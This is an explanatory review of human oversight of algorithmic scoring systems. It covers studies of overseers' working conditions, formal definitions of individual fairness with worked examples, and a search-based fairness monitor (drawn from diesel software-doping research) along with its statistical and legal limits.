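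Faas and colleagues interpret these results using SMART, a model from organisational psychology in which good work is stimulating, lets people master it, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. They argue that oversight therefore has to be designed as a job. Overseers need varied work, some authority over how they do it, and feedback on what their interventions achieve. Otherwise they may lose the attention and motivation that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight.

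The argument is plausible, but 12 people who spent 20 minutes on a task can't show what months of oversight are like. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) therefore followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant and gave feedback on the assistant's behaviour. They found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback mattered.

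Near the end, the researchers added two features to the screen. A filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review made the work more stimulating, and a way to share examples with other tutors created a sense of community. The tutors still didn't know whether their feedback had any effect. The lecturer had wanted to check its quality first, so the team used it to update the assistant only once. The researchers conclude that a better screen can't make up for a missing connection between an overseer's interventions and the system's behaviour. The study had eight tutors and no comparison group, so it can't show how much the new features improved the work or whether the tutors caught more errors.

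### Practical needs

Several studies support the need for enough time per case, information the score lacks, and the power to override the score without penalty. The evidence for needing a record of reasons and a way to contact the developer is narrower, and comes mainly from one study each.

The evidence best supports the claim that overseers need information the score lacks. Caseworkers in Douglas County relied on details from the new report, and German bank staff relied on conversations with customers. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compared scores from a risk assessment used in more than 30 American states with the notes of the caseworkers who used it. The scores did not reflect what the caseworkers had written about risks to families. The notes could also have been wrong, but an overseer who sees only the score cannot notice the disagreement.

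Lack of time was a problem in the grading workshops and in child welfare. Saxena and Guha (2023) observed an agency for two years for *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, and stress that staff use algorithms under time constraints, organisational pressure and limited resources. German risk analysts have far more time, but only because the traffic light decides most of what reaches them. None of these studies varied the time available, so they can't show how much time is enough.

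Several studies suggest that overseers need protection when they override a score, though each offers only limited evidence. In one Douglas County meeting, caseworkers worried that "because of the score" a supervisor would reverse their decision to close a report. Züger and colleagues list fear of serious consequences among the factors that may make bank staff less willing to depart from a recommendation.

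An override can also fail to protect the person it was meant to help. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites reports from Catalonia, where prison services use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk of reoffending. Evaluation teams had lowered some high scores and justified the change, but prosecutors still cited the tool's original score when they opposed release.

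Those cases suggest that a record of reasons is of limited use if the original score can circulate without it. The lending study provides the main interview evidence for keeping records, but that evidence concerns the system's errors more than the overseer's reasoning. Züger and colleagues argue that the system won't improve if a bank doesn't document and analyse wrong recommendations. Gaube and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for hiring software, in which the people who review individual applicants report to other overseers who can stop the system.

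The tutors' experience is the clearest evidence that overseers need a way to reach the developer, so that their corrections can change the system. More studies support the claim that overseers also need answers to their questions. Douglas County's caseworkers speculated about whether an earlier death in the family would raise a score, which a developer could have told them. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare System* (2020) reports that workers who use algorithms every day want to be able to explain them to each other and to policymakers. Only one of the studies it reviewed had asked child-welfare workers about their concerns and needs.

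## Formal definitions of individual fairness

Researchers have formally defined individual fairness in several ways, and the choice of definition can change whether a particular decision counts as fair. Every definition requires a similarity metric, which defines "similar" in numbers so that a program can check for fairness. Choosing this metric is the hardest part.

### A limit on the gap between two outputs

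Cynthia Dwork and four other computer scientists introduced the standard rule in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Later papers usually write it as:

D(P(x), P(y)) ≤ L × d(x, y)

Here x and y are any two people and P is the system, so P(x) is the output for the first person. The similarity metric d measures the distance between the two people, which is 0 if they do not differ in any way that matters for the decision, and D measures the distance between their outputs. The *Lipschitz constant* L limits how quickly outputs may move apart as people become less alike. Dwork and her co-authors left out L because they assumed d was already on the right scale.

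In their version, the output is a set of probabilities. The philosopher Fleisher (2021), in *What’s Fair about Individual Fairness?*, imagines two college applicants with similar grades and test scores, one from a less wealthy family. If wealth should not count, they might be only 0.01 apart. A program gives the wealthier applicant a 90 percent chance of admission and the other 70 percent. To get the output distance, one adds up the differences in the probability of each outcome and halves the total:

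(|0.9 − 0.7| + |0.1 − 0.3|) / 2 = 0.2

With L at 1, the limit is 0.01, so the program breaks the rule.

If a bank always approves one applicant and always refuses another, the distance between their outputs is 1, the maximum. Under this version, the bank cannot use a sharp cut-off, because applicants just above and just below it are nearly identical. It would need a lottery in which the chance of a loan rises gradually with creditworthiness. Biewer and colleagues apply their rule to the scores instead, so it does not check the cut-off.

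Applying the rule to scores loses a useful guarantee. *Fairness Through Awareness* shows that if a system satisfies the original rule and draws an outcome at random from its probabilities, no later processing of that outcome alone can break the rule. The guarantee does not hold if someone applies a cut-off to the probability itself.

*Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) tests a model trained to predict reoffending, using ProPublica's COMPAS data. In 22 percent of the pairs of similar defendants tested, the two scores differed by more than the permitted gap. Shah then squeezed all the scores towards the middle of the scale, so that 0.9 became 0.54 and 0.1 became 0.46. The test then found no violations, but every defendant stayed on the same side of 0.5, so a court that detained everyone above 0.5 would have made the same decisions.

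### Thresholds and adjustable limits

Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, use a threshold rule:

if d(x, y) ≤ ε, then D(P(x), P(y)) ≤ δ

Epsilon (ε) is the distance within which two people count as similar, and delta (δ) is the largest gap allowed between their scores. Suppose ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.1. Two people 0.05 apart may have scores up to 0.1 apart, but two people 0.051 apart may receive any scores. Two people with no relevant difference may also have scores 0.1 apart, which the Lipschitz rule would forbid.

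A system that satisfies the Lipschitz rule with L = 2 also satisfies this threshold rule, because 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) notes the general form of this implication. The converse is false, because a system can satisfy the threshold rule and still treat people with no relevant difference unequally.

Yes-or-no decisions are also a problem if the rule covers every possible applicant. If a refused application is changed in tiny steps until the bank approves it, the decision must flip at some step, and the applications just before and after that step are nearly identical but get opposite results. Wherever such small steps are possible, any bank that approves some people and refuses others will break the rule.

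Gupta and colleagues avoid this with a *runtime* version of individual fairness, which compares only people the system has judged. A bank can satisfy this definition if no applicant was close to the point where its decisions change.

Biewer and colleagues take a middle course with *func-fairness*. One of the two people must be someone the system has actually scored, but the other can be invented:

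D(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ f(d(i, i′))

The rule must hold for every actual person i and every possible input i′. The function f replaces the constant L and can set a different limit for each distance. The rule becomes the Lipschitz rule if f multiplies the distance by L and the check covers every possible person. It becomes the threshold rule if f equals δ up to a distance of ε and sets no limit beyond that.

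Together, d, D and f form the *fairness contract*. Biewer and colleagues exclude the list of people to check so that no one can tailor the limits to particular applicants.

### A small jump and a large one

An example in the appendix to their paper shows why they wanted more than a single constant. An employer's software gives each job candidate marks between 0 and 1 for education, experience, personality, mental ability and special skills. It converts each mark into a subscore of up to 0.2 and adds the five together. The distance between two candidates is:

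d = √(sum of the five squared differences in marks / 5)

A candidate, John (not the doctoral applicant), has 0.5 for each of the first four marks and 0.2 for skills. Each 0.5 adds 0.12 to his score and his skills mark adds 0.05, so he scores 4 × 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.53. An invented candidate, Synthia, has the same marks except for 0.19 in skills, which adds 0.02, so she scores 0.50. The distance between their marks is √(0.01² / 5), or about 0.0045, and their scores are 0.03 apart.

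Biewer and colleagues consider this small jump fair, since the job requires a minimum level of skill. To allow it, L must be at least 0.03 / 0.00447, or about 6.71.

Biewer and colleagues then change how the software converts skills into part of the score. John's skills value of 0.2 now adds 0.19, for a total of 0.67. Another invented candidate, Synclair, has a skills value of 0.13, which adds 0.01, for a total of 0.49. The distance between the two candidates is √(0.07² / 5), or about 0.0313, and their scores differ by 0.18. Biewer and colleagues assume that such a large difference is unfair, but it is below the Lipschitz limit of 6.71 × 0.0313, or about 0.21, so the comparison passes.

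Their alternative is a function with three steps:

- f(d) = 0.001 + 8d for distances up to 0.01
- f(d) = 0.001 + 4d for distances above 0.01 and up to 0.1
- f(d) = 0.001 + 2d for larger distances

The limit is about 0.037 for John and Synthia (0.001 + 8 × 0.0045) and about 0.126 for John and Synclair (0.001 + 4 × 0.0313).

| | Distance between candidates | Gap in scores | Lipschitz limit | Stepped limit |
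|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Synthia, first system | 0.0045 | 0.03 | 0.03 (passes) | 0.037 (passes) |
| John and Synclair, second system | 0.0313 | 0.18 | 0.21 (passes) | 0.126 (fails) |

The Lipschitz constant L limits how steeply a score may rise, but not how much it may rise in total. The first system's score rises by 0.03 over a skill difference of 0.01, and the second's by 0.18 over a difference of 0.07. The second rise is six times as large but slightly less steep on average, so any L that allows the first rise also allows the second.

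This depends on the second rise being spread out. If the software added the whole 0.18 between skill marks of 0.13 and 0.14, a Lipschitz check of every possible pair would catch it, because candidates on either side would be only 0.0045 apart. A check of John alone would still miss it, since the nearest candidate with the low score would be 0.0313 away from him.

The stepped function allows a score gap of 0.081 at a distance of 0.01 but only about 0.041 just beyond that distance, so, oddly, candidates who are slightly less alike must receive more similar scores. Keeping the limit at 0.081 up to a distance of 0.02 would remove this drop without changing either verdict. Biewer and colleagues stress that the function is only an illustration.

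Whether the pair passes also depends on the metric. If the employer counted a difference in skills twice as heavily, John and Synclair would be 0.0626 apart, the stepped limit would rise to 0.251, and their gap of 0.18 would fall within it.

### Who decides which people are similar

Raw differences between people's records are a poor guide to similarity. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit person, who look very different but may have a similar risk of stroke. Someone has to choose which differences matter for the decision and how much.

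Dwork and her co-authors expected a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose it. They did not want to leave the choice to the company using the system, and they wanted the metric to be public and open to revision. A company would still have some freedom. With the same metric of creditworthiness, for instance, one lender could advertise to people with good credit and another to people with poor credit.

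Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, say that the difficulty of obtaining a metric has prevented wide use of individual fairness. They propose learning one from experts' answers to questions of the form "is person i more similar to j or to k?", which may be easier to answer than "how similar are i and j?" Their model assumes that an expert chooses k with probability:

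1 / (1 + e^−(d(i, j)² − d(i, k)²))

If j and k are equally far from i, the probability of answering that k is closer is 50 percent. If the squared distance to j is greater by 1, the probability is 73 percent. The algorithm estimates the weights that best explain many such answers. It allows for occasional mistakes, whereas an earlier method required every answer to be correct.

Olson and colleagues prove that the estimated metric approaches the true one as the number of people in the comparisons grows. The theorem assumes that experts answer a constant share of all possible questions, which could be a lot of work. With 100 people there are 485,100 questions, and even 1 percent of them is about 4,850. Doubling the number of people multiplies both numbers by about eight. The answers also don't determine how large a difference in scores is fair at a given distance.

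Shah asked people about both similarity and acceptable score gaps. Ten annotators first judged whether a risk tool should treat the two COMPAS defendants in a pair similarly. There were 500 pairs of black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants, and the profiles left out race. Agreement was moderate, at 0.55 and 0.51 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

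Shah then recruited 30 black and 30 white respondents, who each saw 200 pairs of similar defendants with their risk scores and judged whether the gap between the scores was acceptable. By one estimate, the typical black respondent was as likely to accept as to reject a gap of 0.039, while for the typical white respondent that gap was 0.063. This difference could be due to chance. The groups also judged different defendants, so even a clear difference might have come from the cases instead of the respondents.

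Disagreement within each group was larger. By a stricter estimate, the middle half of black respondents had limits from 0.02 to 0.10, and the middle half of white respondents had limits from 0.035 to 0.178. If a regulator adopted the median, many people would consider the limit too loose or too strict.

Larger panels would give a more precise median, but they would not remove a prejudice that most members share. Fleisher makes this objection to learning metrics from human judgments. Averaging works if people's mistakes are random, but if most people overstate the differences between black and white defendants, the metric will also overstate them.

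Using a separate metric for each group doesn't solve this problem. Shah points out that a rule that compares people only within their own community would allow a system to give everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a score of 1.

*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) proposes an experiment on whether race belongs in the similarity metric for reoffending scores. Crowdworkers would see pairs of defendants who are very similar under a metric but have very different risk scores, and judge whether the difference is fair. Comparing the answers for metrics with and without race would show which metric better matches public opinion, though the public could be wrong about what is fair.

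Leaving race out is not enough because, as the survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) notes, a detail such as a postcode can stand in for it. If a lender's software uses postcodes but the similarity metric ignores them, comparing two applicants who differ only in postcode can expose the problem. Different scores will pass this check, however, if the metric counts postcode as a relevant difference.

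In Alexa's case at the hypothetical university, the monitor raised the alarm because her counterpart's university was next to hers in the ranking, which made the two applicants very similar under the metric. Suppose instead that each place in the ranking adds 0.01 to the distance and lowers the score by 0.01. With L at 1, attending a university 50 places lower could lower an applicant's score by half the scale without raising an alarm. If students of colour mostly attended lower-ranked universities, they would bear most of that penalty.

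### A bank that refuses everyone

Suppose the bank that scored Ana and Ben starts refusing every applicant. The distance between any two outputs is now 0, so the bank satisfies individual fairness under every metric. A monitor like that of Biewer and colleagues would give each refused applicant the best possible fairness score, 1.

Fleisher argues that individual fairness can't be the definition of fairness, and gives two examples. In one, a college rejects every applicant. In the other, the makers of a risk tool add the same unjustified amount to every defendant's score, which leaves the differences between scores unchanged but makes every defendant look more dangerous.

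A defender could call such treatment unjust or harmful without calling it unfair. Fleisher replies that a rejected candidate who complained of unfairness would be using the word correctly. The label matters less to an overseer than the fact that comparing people can't reveal a mistake that affects them all equally. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that fairness notions should rest on comparisons, and that any individual unfairness should leave finite evidence. Ben's refusal and Ana's loan together provide such evidence, but there is none at the bank that refuses everyone.

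Fleisher recommends using individual fairness alongside group measures, but some group measures would miss this problem too. In both towns, the bank approves 0 percent of applicants and wrongly refuses 100 percent of those who would have repaid. Checking the bank's predictions against actual repayments could reveal the mistake, but the bank collects no new repayment records if it lends to nobody.

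His objection about moral judgments is more fundamental. Suppose one university prefers white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. Another adds points to black applicants' test scores because they have had less access to test preparation. With a suitable metric, either university can satisfy the rule. To explain why the first policy is worse, someone must already have a view about which uses of race are fair. The rule can't supply that view, but it can help people apply one consistently across thousands of cases.

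Fleisher also doubts that a suitable metric always exists. In his example, an admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then raises her test score by 20 points, but the committee still can't choose. If being unable to choose means that both are equally far from the ideal applicant, Claire's distance must be the same before and after her improvement. But her improvement must also have brought her closer, which is a contradiction.

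This argument assumes that the metric has to rank applicants by merit. A fairness check requires only a limit on how differently the college may treat any two of them. The metric could set the distance between Bridget and Claire at 0.05 both before and after the new test, and the distance between the two versions of Claire at 0.01, without contradiction. The committee would still have to justify those distances, which is difficult when they combine charity work with scientific talent.

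### Why two cut-offs can look fair or unfair

Ana and Ben's original bank equalised the two towns' approval rates by setting the cut-off at 640 points for Ana's town and 655 for Ben's, so Ana got a loan with 648 points and Ben was refused one with 649. Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that such apparent conflicts between group and individual fairness are really conflicts between beliefs about why the groups differ.

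Someone who thinks that scores in Ana's town are lower because of residents' own choices will compare the raw scores. Ana and Ben are one point apart, so their opposite results look unfair. Someone who thinks that unjust obstacles lowered the scores in Ana's town might add 15 points to every score there before comparing. Ana then has 663 points, 14 more than Ben, and it is no longer clear that the bank treated similar people differently. A single cut-off of 655 on the adjusted scores would give loans to the same people as the two original cut-offs.

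Each belief therefore has an individual and a group version. Comparing people by raw scores is consistent with calibration, which accepts different approval rates if the groups repay at different rates, while comparing them by adjusted scores is consistent with equal approval rates. In Binns's example of an adjusted score, 1500 on a college admission test is treated as equal to 1600 if the applicant belongs to a disadvantaged group.

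Binns argues persuasively that the two kinds of fairness need not rest on different principles, but this doesn't determine how many points the bank should add. If the bank chose 15 only because that made the approval rates equal, the individual check would add no independent evidence of fairness. A flat adjustment also helps people in Ana's town who never faced the obstacles. Conflicts still arise in practice because methods for equalising groups often don't start from an agreed metric. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) addresses adjustments for group fairness that can give similar people different odds.

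*Fairness Through Awareness* shows how much a given metric allows outcomes to differ between groups. If each applicant in one town is matched with one in another so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible, that average is the *Earthmover distance* between the two groups. If it is 0.08 and L is 1, the towns' approval rates can differ by at most 8 percentage points under the original rule. A metric that treats the towns' applicants as very different allows a larger gap, so choosing a metric is partly a choice about how much group outcomes may differ.

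Binns also distinguishes individual fairness from *individual justice*, the idea that a decision maker should consider each person's circumstances instead of generalising from similar people. A system that satisfies individual fairness still gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features. If Ben has just accepted a better-paid job and the form has no place to mention it, the bank could treat him exactly like his counterparts and still misjudge him. Binns sees this as a reason to involve a person who can consider information the software leaves out.

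### When unequal treatment is discrimination

Biewer and colleagues define discrimination as treating similar cases differently, or different cases alike, "without justifying reason". They think judgements about such reasons are largely impossible to formalise, so breaking a fairness contract does not prove unlawful discrimination. For example, the doctoral applicant John's negative fairness score pointed to a scoring error rather than discrimination.

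Satisfying a contract doesn't prove that a system is lawful. The contract might accept postcode as a relevant difference even when it mainly serves as a substitute for ethnicity. The formulas also cover only half of the definition, because they limit how differently a system may treat people but never require it to treat them differently. An employer could give every candidate the same timed typing test, including one whose disability affects their hands, and score them all by the same rule. The system might pass a check for excessive differences even though that candidate may have needed a different test.

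If Ben's bank justified refusing him by citing expected job losses in his town, the fairness score would be the same whether that explanation was true or an excuse. An overseer would need to ask for evidence and find out whether Ben's own job was at risk.

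## A monitor that searches for unequal treatment person by person

Under func-fairness, a system treats an applicant fairly only if the contract's limit holds between that applicant and every possible input. A bank or university rarely has time to check them all before it decides. Biewer and colleagues therefore designed a monitor that spends a limited time searching for the comparison that exceeds the limit most. They described it in an August 2023 preprint and an April 2024 journal article, *Software doping analysis for human oversight*. The monitor must be able to query the scoring system but doesn't need access to its internals.

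### Origin in diesel testing

The method comes from research on *software doping*, in which software contains hidden functions that work against the user's interest. At the time of the diesel scandal, the official European test prescribed a car's speed for each of 1,180 seconds, so software could easily recognise the test. Biewer and colleagues wanted to know whether a car's emissions would stay low on a slightly different drive. They let the speed differ from the official test by up to 15 km/h at any moment, set a limit on how much emissions could change as a result, and had a program search for a drive on which the change exceeded that limit.

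They tried this on two Audi A6 diesels, using recorded drives to predict nitrogen oxide emissions. For the 2020 car, they predicted 86 milligrams per kilometre on the official test and allowed 88 more. The search found a drive with predicted emissions of 182 milligrams, 8 above the limit of 174. For the 2021 car, they predicted 9 milligrams and allowed 40 more. In 100 runs, the search found nothing above 11.

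The researchers did not test the suspicious drive with the real car, so the violation is only a prediction. A search could take up to 3,000 steps, and driving them all would have taken 41 days without a break. Scoring software is much easier to test this way because it can answer thousands of queries in the time a single drive takes. But there is no standard applicant to serve as a baseline, as the official test did for emissions, so the monitor compares everything with the person under review.

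### The permitted gap minus the actual gap

The fairness score for an actual applicant a and a counterpart s is:

F(a, s) = f(d(a, s)) − D(P(a), P(s))

The first part is the largest gap the contract permits between the outputs for two people this far apart, and the second is the actual gap. If the contract permits a gap of 0.10 and the outputs are 0.15 apart, F is −0.05. F is negative when the actual gap exceeds the limit, and zero or positive otherwise.

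Before showing the result to an overseer, the monitor divides F by the limit to get the *normalised* score. In this example, the score is −0.05 / 0.10, or −0.5. A score of −n means that the gap is n + 1 times the limit, so −0.5 means one and a half times the limit and −2 means three times. The highest possible score is 1, when the two outputs are identical.

### How the search works

The monitor looks for the counterpart with the lowest F:

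1. It starts with a copy of the applicant's own profile.
2. It proposes a changed profile.
3. It queries the scoring system with that profile and calculates F.
4. If this is the lowest F so far, it stores the score and the profile.
5. It chooses whether to continue from the new profile or the previous one. It always moves to a profile with a lower F. If F is higher, it moves with probability e^(−β × increase in F), where β is a setting that controls how readily it accepts worse steps.
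6. It returns to step 2 until time runs out, then reports the lowest score and its counterpart.

Suppose β is 50 and the contract permits a gap of 0.02 even between identical people. A very short search might go as follows:

| Profile | Limit | Gap | F | Chance of moving there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant's own | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | (start) |
| Slightly lower test result | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 61% |
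| Also a university one place lower | 0.07 | 0.12 | −0.05 | 100% |
| Also a lower grade average | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 3% |

The first change raises F, but the monitor happens to accept it and finds a violation at the next step. If it accepted only changes that lowered F, it could get stuck at a profile with a lower F than its neighbours but far from the lowest overall. The last change would raise F by 0.07, so the monitor will probably reject it and try another change from the third profile. If it finds nothing lower before time runs out, it reports a normalised score of −0.05 / 0.07, or about −0.71.

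Biewer and colleagues leave open how the monitor proposes changes, and a poor choice could make the search much less useful. A monitor that rarely changed the university would probably miss a violation that depends on it.

### A proof of breach, but no proof of fairness

A negative score proves that the system broke the contract for this applicant, because the monitor has found two actual outputs that are too far apart. Anyone with query access can confirm this by submitting the two profiles again and measuring the gap. The proof assumes that the system always gives the same output for the same input.

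A positive score doesn't rule out violations among the profiles the monitor never tried. Computer scientists would call the monitor *sound*, because every violation it reports is real, but not *complete*, because it can miss violations. A longer search is less likely to miss one, but any random search with a time limit still can.

If the system has few inputs, an exhaustive check may be possible. Suppose a university's software uses the rank of an applicant's last university among 500, a grade average with 31 possible values and a test result from 0 to 100. That makes about 1.57 million profiles, which the university could score in 26 minutes at 1,000 queries a second. It could then compare every applicant with all of these profiles, and a positive result would prove that the system kept to the contract. The random search is more useful for a system with 15 or several hundred inputs, which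 has too many possible profiles to check them all.

### When the lowest score is not the most revealing

The monitor searches for the lowest F and normalises it only afterwards, so it can hide the clearest evidence. Suppose it finds two counterparts for the same applicant:

| | Limit | Gap | F | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fairly different person | 0.40 | 0.46 | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| A very similar person | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.50 |

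The monitor reports the first counterpart because −0.06 is lower than −0.05. The overseer sees a gap 15 percent over the limit between two people who differ in many ways, and could reasonably dismiss it. The overseer never sees the comparison with the second counterpart, who is much more like the applicant, even though that gap is 50 percent over the limit.

Because of the same design, positive scores show less about how far a person was from unfair treatment than Biewer and colleagues expected. The search starts by comparing the applicant with an identical copy, for whom F equals the smallest limit in a typical contract. In their hiring example, that limit is 0.001. If the counterpart closest to unfair treatment has a limit of 0.10 and a gap of 0.095, F is 0.005, which is higher than 0.001, so the monitor keeps the identical copy. It then reports a perfect score of 1, although the system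 used 95 percent of the gap permitted for that counterpart. Under a plain Lipschitz rule, the limit for identical people is 0, so the starting score is 0 divided by 0, and Biewer and colleagues let whoever sets up the monitor choose its value.

Searching for the lowest normalised score would fix both problems. The identical copy would start at 1, and any comparison with a lower score would replace it. However, rounding could then distort the score when the limit is very small. If the software rounds its outputs to two decimal places, rounding alone could produce a gap of 0.01 between almost identical people, and with a limit of 0.001 the normalised score would be −9. The contract would need a minimum limit large enough to allow for rounding.

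### Three flags among 4,096 applicants

Biewer and colleagues describe a hypothetical university where Unica oversees 4,096 applications. They based the example partly on a controversial algorithm for evaluating doctoral applicants that the University of Texas decided in 2020 to stop using. The software in the example scores applicants on the ranking of their last university, their grade average and a test result. According to *Taming the AI Monster*, a shorter account by Baum, Biewer and colleagues, Unica must decide a case herself if she suspects unfairness.

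Three applicants have a negative score, and Alexa's flag is the one that leads Unica to suspect racial discrimination. The example ends there. In practice, correcting only Alexa's result might not be enough. If the software marks down her university, other applicants from it may also have lost points, and Unica would need to check their results even if the monitor had not flagged them.

Unica rejects John, whom the software had overrated. Besides his poor test result, his file lists a grade average of 1.8 and an online university with a bad reputation.

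The third applicant, Eugene, has a top score, while his counterpart has an average one. Unica suspects that the software overrated him, but he would go through with either score, so she changes nothing. A monitor could help by prioritizing cases where the counterpart would get a different decision. It shouldn't hide the others, though, since Eugene's score would matter if the university also used it to award scholarships.

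If the monitor flags many applicants, or Unica notices a worrying pattern, Biewer and colleagues recommend that she make sure nobody uses the system until someone has found out why. The university might then abandon the system or stop using it for particular groups. Unica should also report her findings to the developers, which would give them the kind of feedback mostly missing in the study of university tutors.

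### How many flags would be real

All three of Unica's flags point to a plausible fault in the software. A real overseer would probably see many flags that don't. A negative score proves a breach of the contract, but the contract may be too strict or may not account for a good reason for the difference.

Suppose that 40 of a university's 4,000 decisions are unfair, and that the monitor flags 80 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest:

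| | Unfair decisions | Fair decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 198 | 230 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 3,762 | 3,770 |

Only 32 of the 230 flags, or about 14 percent, mark unfair decisions. The monitor tells fair decisions from unfair ones better than the cautious reviewer at the bank does (its d′ is about 2.5, compared with 1.4), but there are 99 fair decisions for every unfair one, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If 400 decisions were unfair, about 64 percent of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

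An overseer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 86 percent of the time, and might soon make a habit of it. For half the flags to be correct, the monitor's false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to 0.8 percent. A looser contract would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would also miss more unfair decisions.

The monitor could still make human review much more useful. Suppose that the cautious reviewer, who rejects 70 percent of unfair decisions and 20 percent of fair ones, checks all 4,000 decisions without a monitor. The reviewer would correct 28 unfair decisions and wrongly reverse 792 fair ones. If the reviewer checked only the 230 flagged decisions, and was just as good at judging them, they would correct about 22 unfair decisions and wrongly reverse about 40 fair ones. The university would lose six corrections but avoid some 750 new mistakes. This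 would be better than having no reviewer only if leaving an unfair decision in place is at least 1.8 times as harmful as wrongly reversing a fair one.

These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured them for this monitor. A reviewer could do better on flagged cases because the counterpart shows where to look. The reviewer could also do worse, because a fair decision that breaks the contract is likely to look unfair.

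### Counterparts who could not exist

The search can propose any input the software accepts, including applicants who could not exist. For example, it might compare a 40-year-old applicant with a 19-year-old who has 15 years of work experience. Biewer and colleagues accept this because they would rather show the overseer some irrelevant comparisons than miss unfair treatment. They also expect a competent overseer to recognise an implausible counterpart.

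This reply works when the counterpart is obviously impossible, but a combination of income, debt and savings can be very unlikely without looking odd. The monitor also shows only one counterpart, so an implausible one with the lowest F can displace a plausible one. The overseer would then correctly dismiss the flag and never see the plausible counterpart.

In their work on cars, Biewer and colleagues restricted the search to drives close to the official test. A bank could similarly exclude impossible combinations, or have the monitor show the five worst counterparts instead of one. But if the bank excluded too much, the monitor might again miss unfair treatment.

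### Limits that nobody can justify

Biewer and colleagues could base their tolerances for diesel cars on legal emission limits, which allowed cars from 2020 to emit 88 milligrams more on the road than in the laboratory. No comparable rule limits how much two applicants' scores may differ. Biewer and colleagues concede that scoring systems are too diverse for them to recommend a metric or a limit, and say that experts from several disciplines will have to determine both for each context.

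They place some of the responsibility on public authorities and certifiers, who could require suitable contracts. Until someone requires them, a university could remove an awkward flag by changing the limit. If it raised the limit in the earlier example from 0.10 to 0.16, a gap of 0.15 would no longer count as a violation, although neither person's score had changed. The university would at least have to write down the new limit, so an outsider could ask for the reason. This is an advantage over relying on an overseer's private sense of what looks unfair, but it does not show that any particular limit is right.

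Even with a well-chosen contract, the monitor checks only one of the five places where Biewer and colleagues say unfairness can arise, the system itself. The others are the world, the input data, a person's interpretation of the output and the final decision. If a girl could not go to school, the software may treat her like everyone else who lacks the same qualifications, and the monitor will detect no unfairness. The final decision may also be fair even when the system is unfair. Software might mark down an excellent applicant because of age, when the employer already had a good reason to reject that person for forging a diploma.

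### What the overseer gains, and what the law might require

Biewer and colleagues assess the monitor from the perspectives of psychology, philosophy and law. On the psychological side, they argue that warnings should make overseers more aware of what is happening and help them judge when to trust the system. With experience, an overseer might learn to predict where the software goes wrong. These are hypotheses to treat with caution, since in the experiments, explanations often changed people's trust without improving their judgment. An interface could reduce the risk of false reassurance by replacing the positive score with a plain statement such as "no violation found in 10,000 comparisons".

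The philosophical argument starts from the premise that people are morally responsible for a result only if they could know enough about what they were doing. Without a monitor, Unica has no good way of knowing whether the scores are unfair, so it makes little sense to blame her for approving an unfair one. A monitor makes it reasonable to expect her to notice and resolve at least some unfair cases, which makes her more than a "mere button-pusher".

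This is persuasive for the violations the monitor finds. But a university might blame Unica for violations the monitor misses, because she had a tool for detecting unfairness. Green's warning about shifting blame to front-line workers applies here too. It would be fair to blame Unica for ignoring Alexa's flag, but not for missing a counterpart that the search never tried.

Biewer and colleagues argue that monitoring could help at three stages: when a provider prepares a system for the market, while a deployer uses it, and when the provider has to correct faults. They conclude that the law requires using such a tool if it is the only way to ensure effective human oversight. That condition is hard to meet, because a lender might instead adopt a readable score or have staff assess a sample of applications with the score hidden. Nobody has yet shown that the monitor makes oversight effective,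 so a court would have little basis for requiring it.

### Whether applicants should see their counterparts

If applicants knew their counterparts, they could game the system by changing a small detail in their own application to get a better score. Biewer and colleagues therefore suggest that limiting access to the results might be reasonable.

The risk depends on whether the person can change the detail. A borrower could close a credit card or move money between accounts, but Alexa can't change where she studied. If a trivial change to a form greatly improves someone's score, the operator has reason to correct the scoring as well as hide the result. Restricting access could also conflict with the right to an explanation, because a counterpart is much like the explanation the Court of Justice suggested in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria*.

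Secrecy would also weaken one of the monitor's most promising legal uses. Someone who sues for discrimination normally has to prove the facts. But Biewer and colleagues cite case law in which the Court of Justice shifts the burden of proof to the other side if there is initial evidence of discrimination and the person would otherwise have no effective way to enforce the ban on discrimination. They suggest that the monitor could supply this initial evidence, but applicants would need to see it to benefit much from it.

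A counterpart might not be enough for a legal claim. EU law prohibits discrimination by private organisations only on certain grounds and in certain areas, such as employment. The university someone attended is not one of those grounds, so Alexa would also need evidence linking it to race, like the information Unica found. Biewer and colleagues want lawmakers to consider a broader ban for software. They argue that, out of respect for private individuals' choices, the law leaves them some freedom to discriminate, but that a program has no such choices to respect. An organisation could still defend unequal treatment by giving an objective reason.

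### Is the fairness score less opaque than the risk score?

An overseer can see how the monitor calculated a negative fairness score if the screen shows the counterpart, both outputs and the limit. With a limit of 0.10 and a gap of 0.15, the calculation takes one subtraction and one division. But the Allegheny supervisor who sees a risk score of 17 has nothing to recalculate, so a negative fairness score is much less opaque than the risk score it is used to check.

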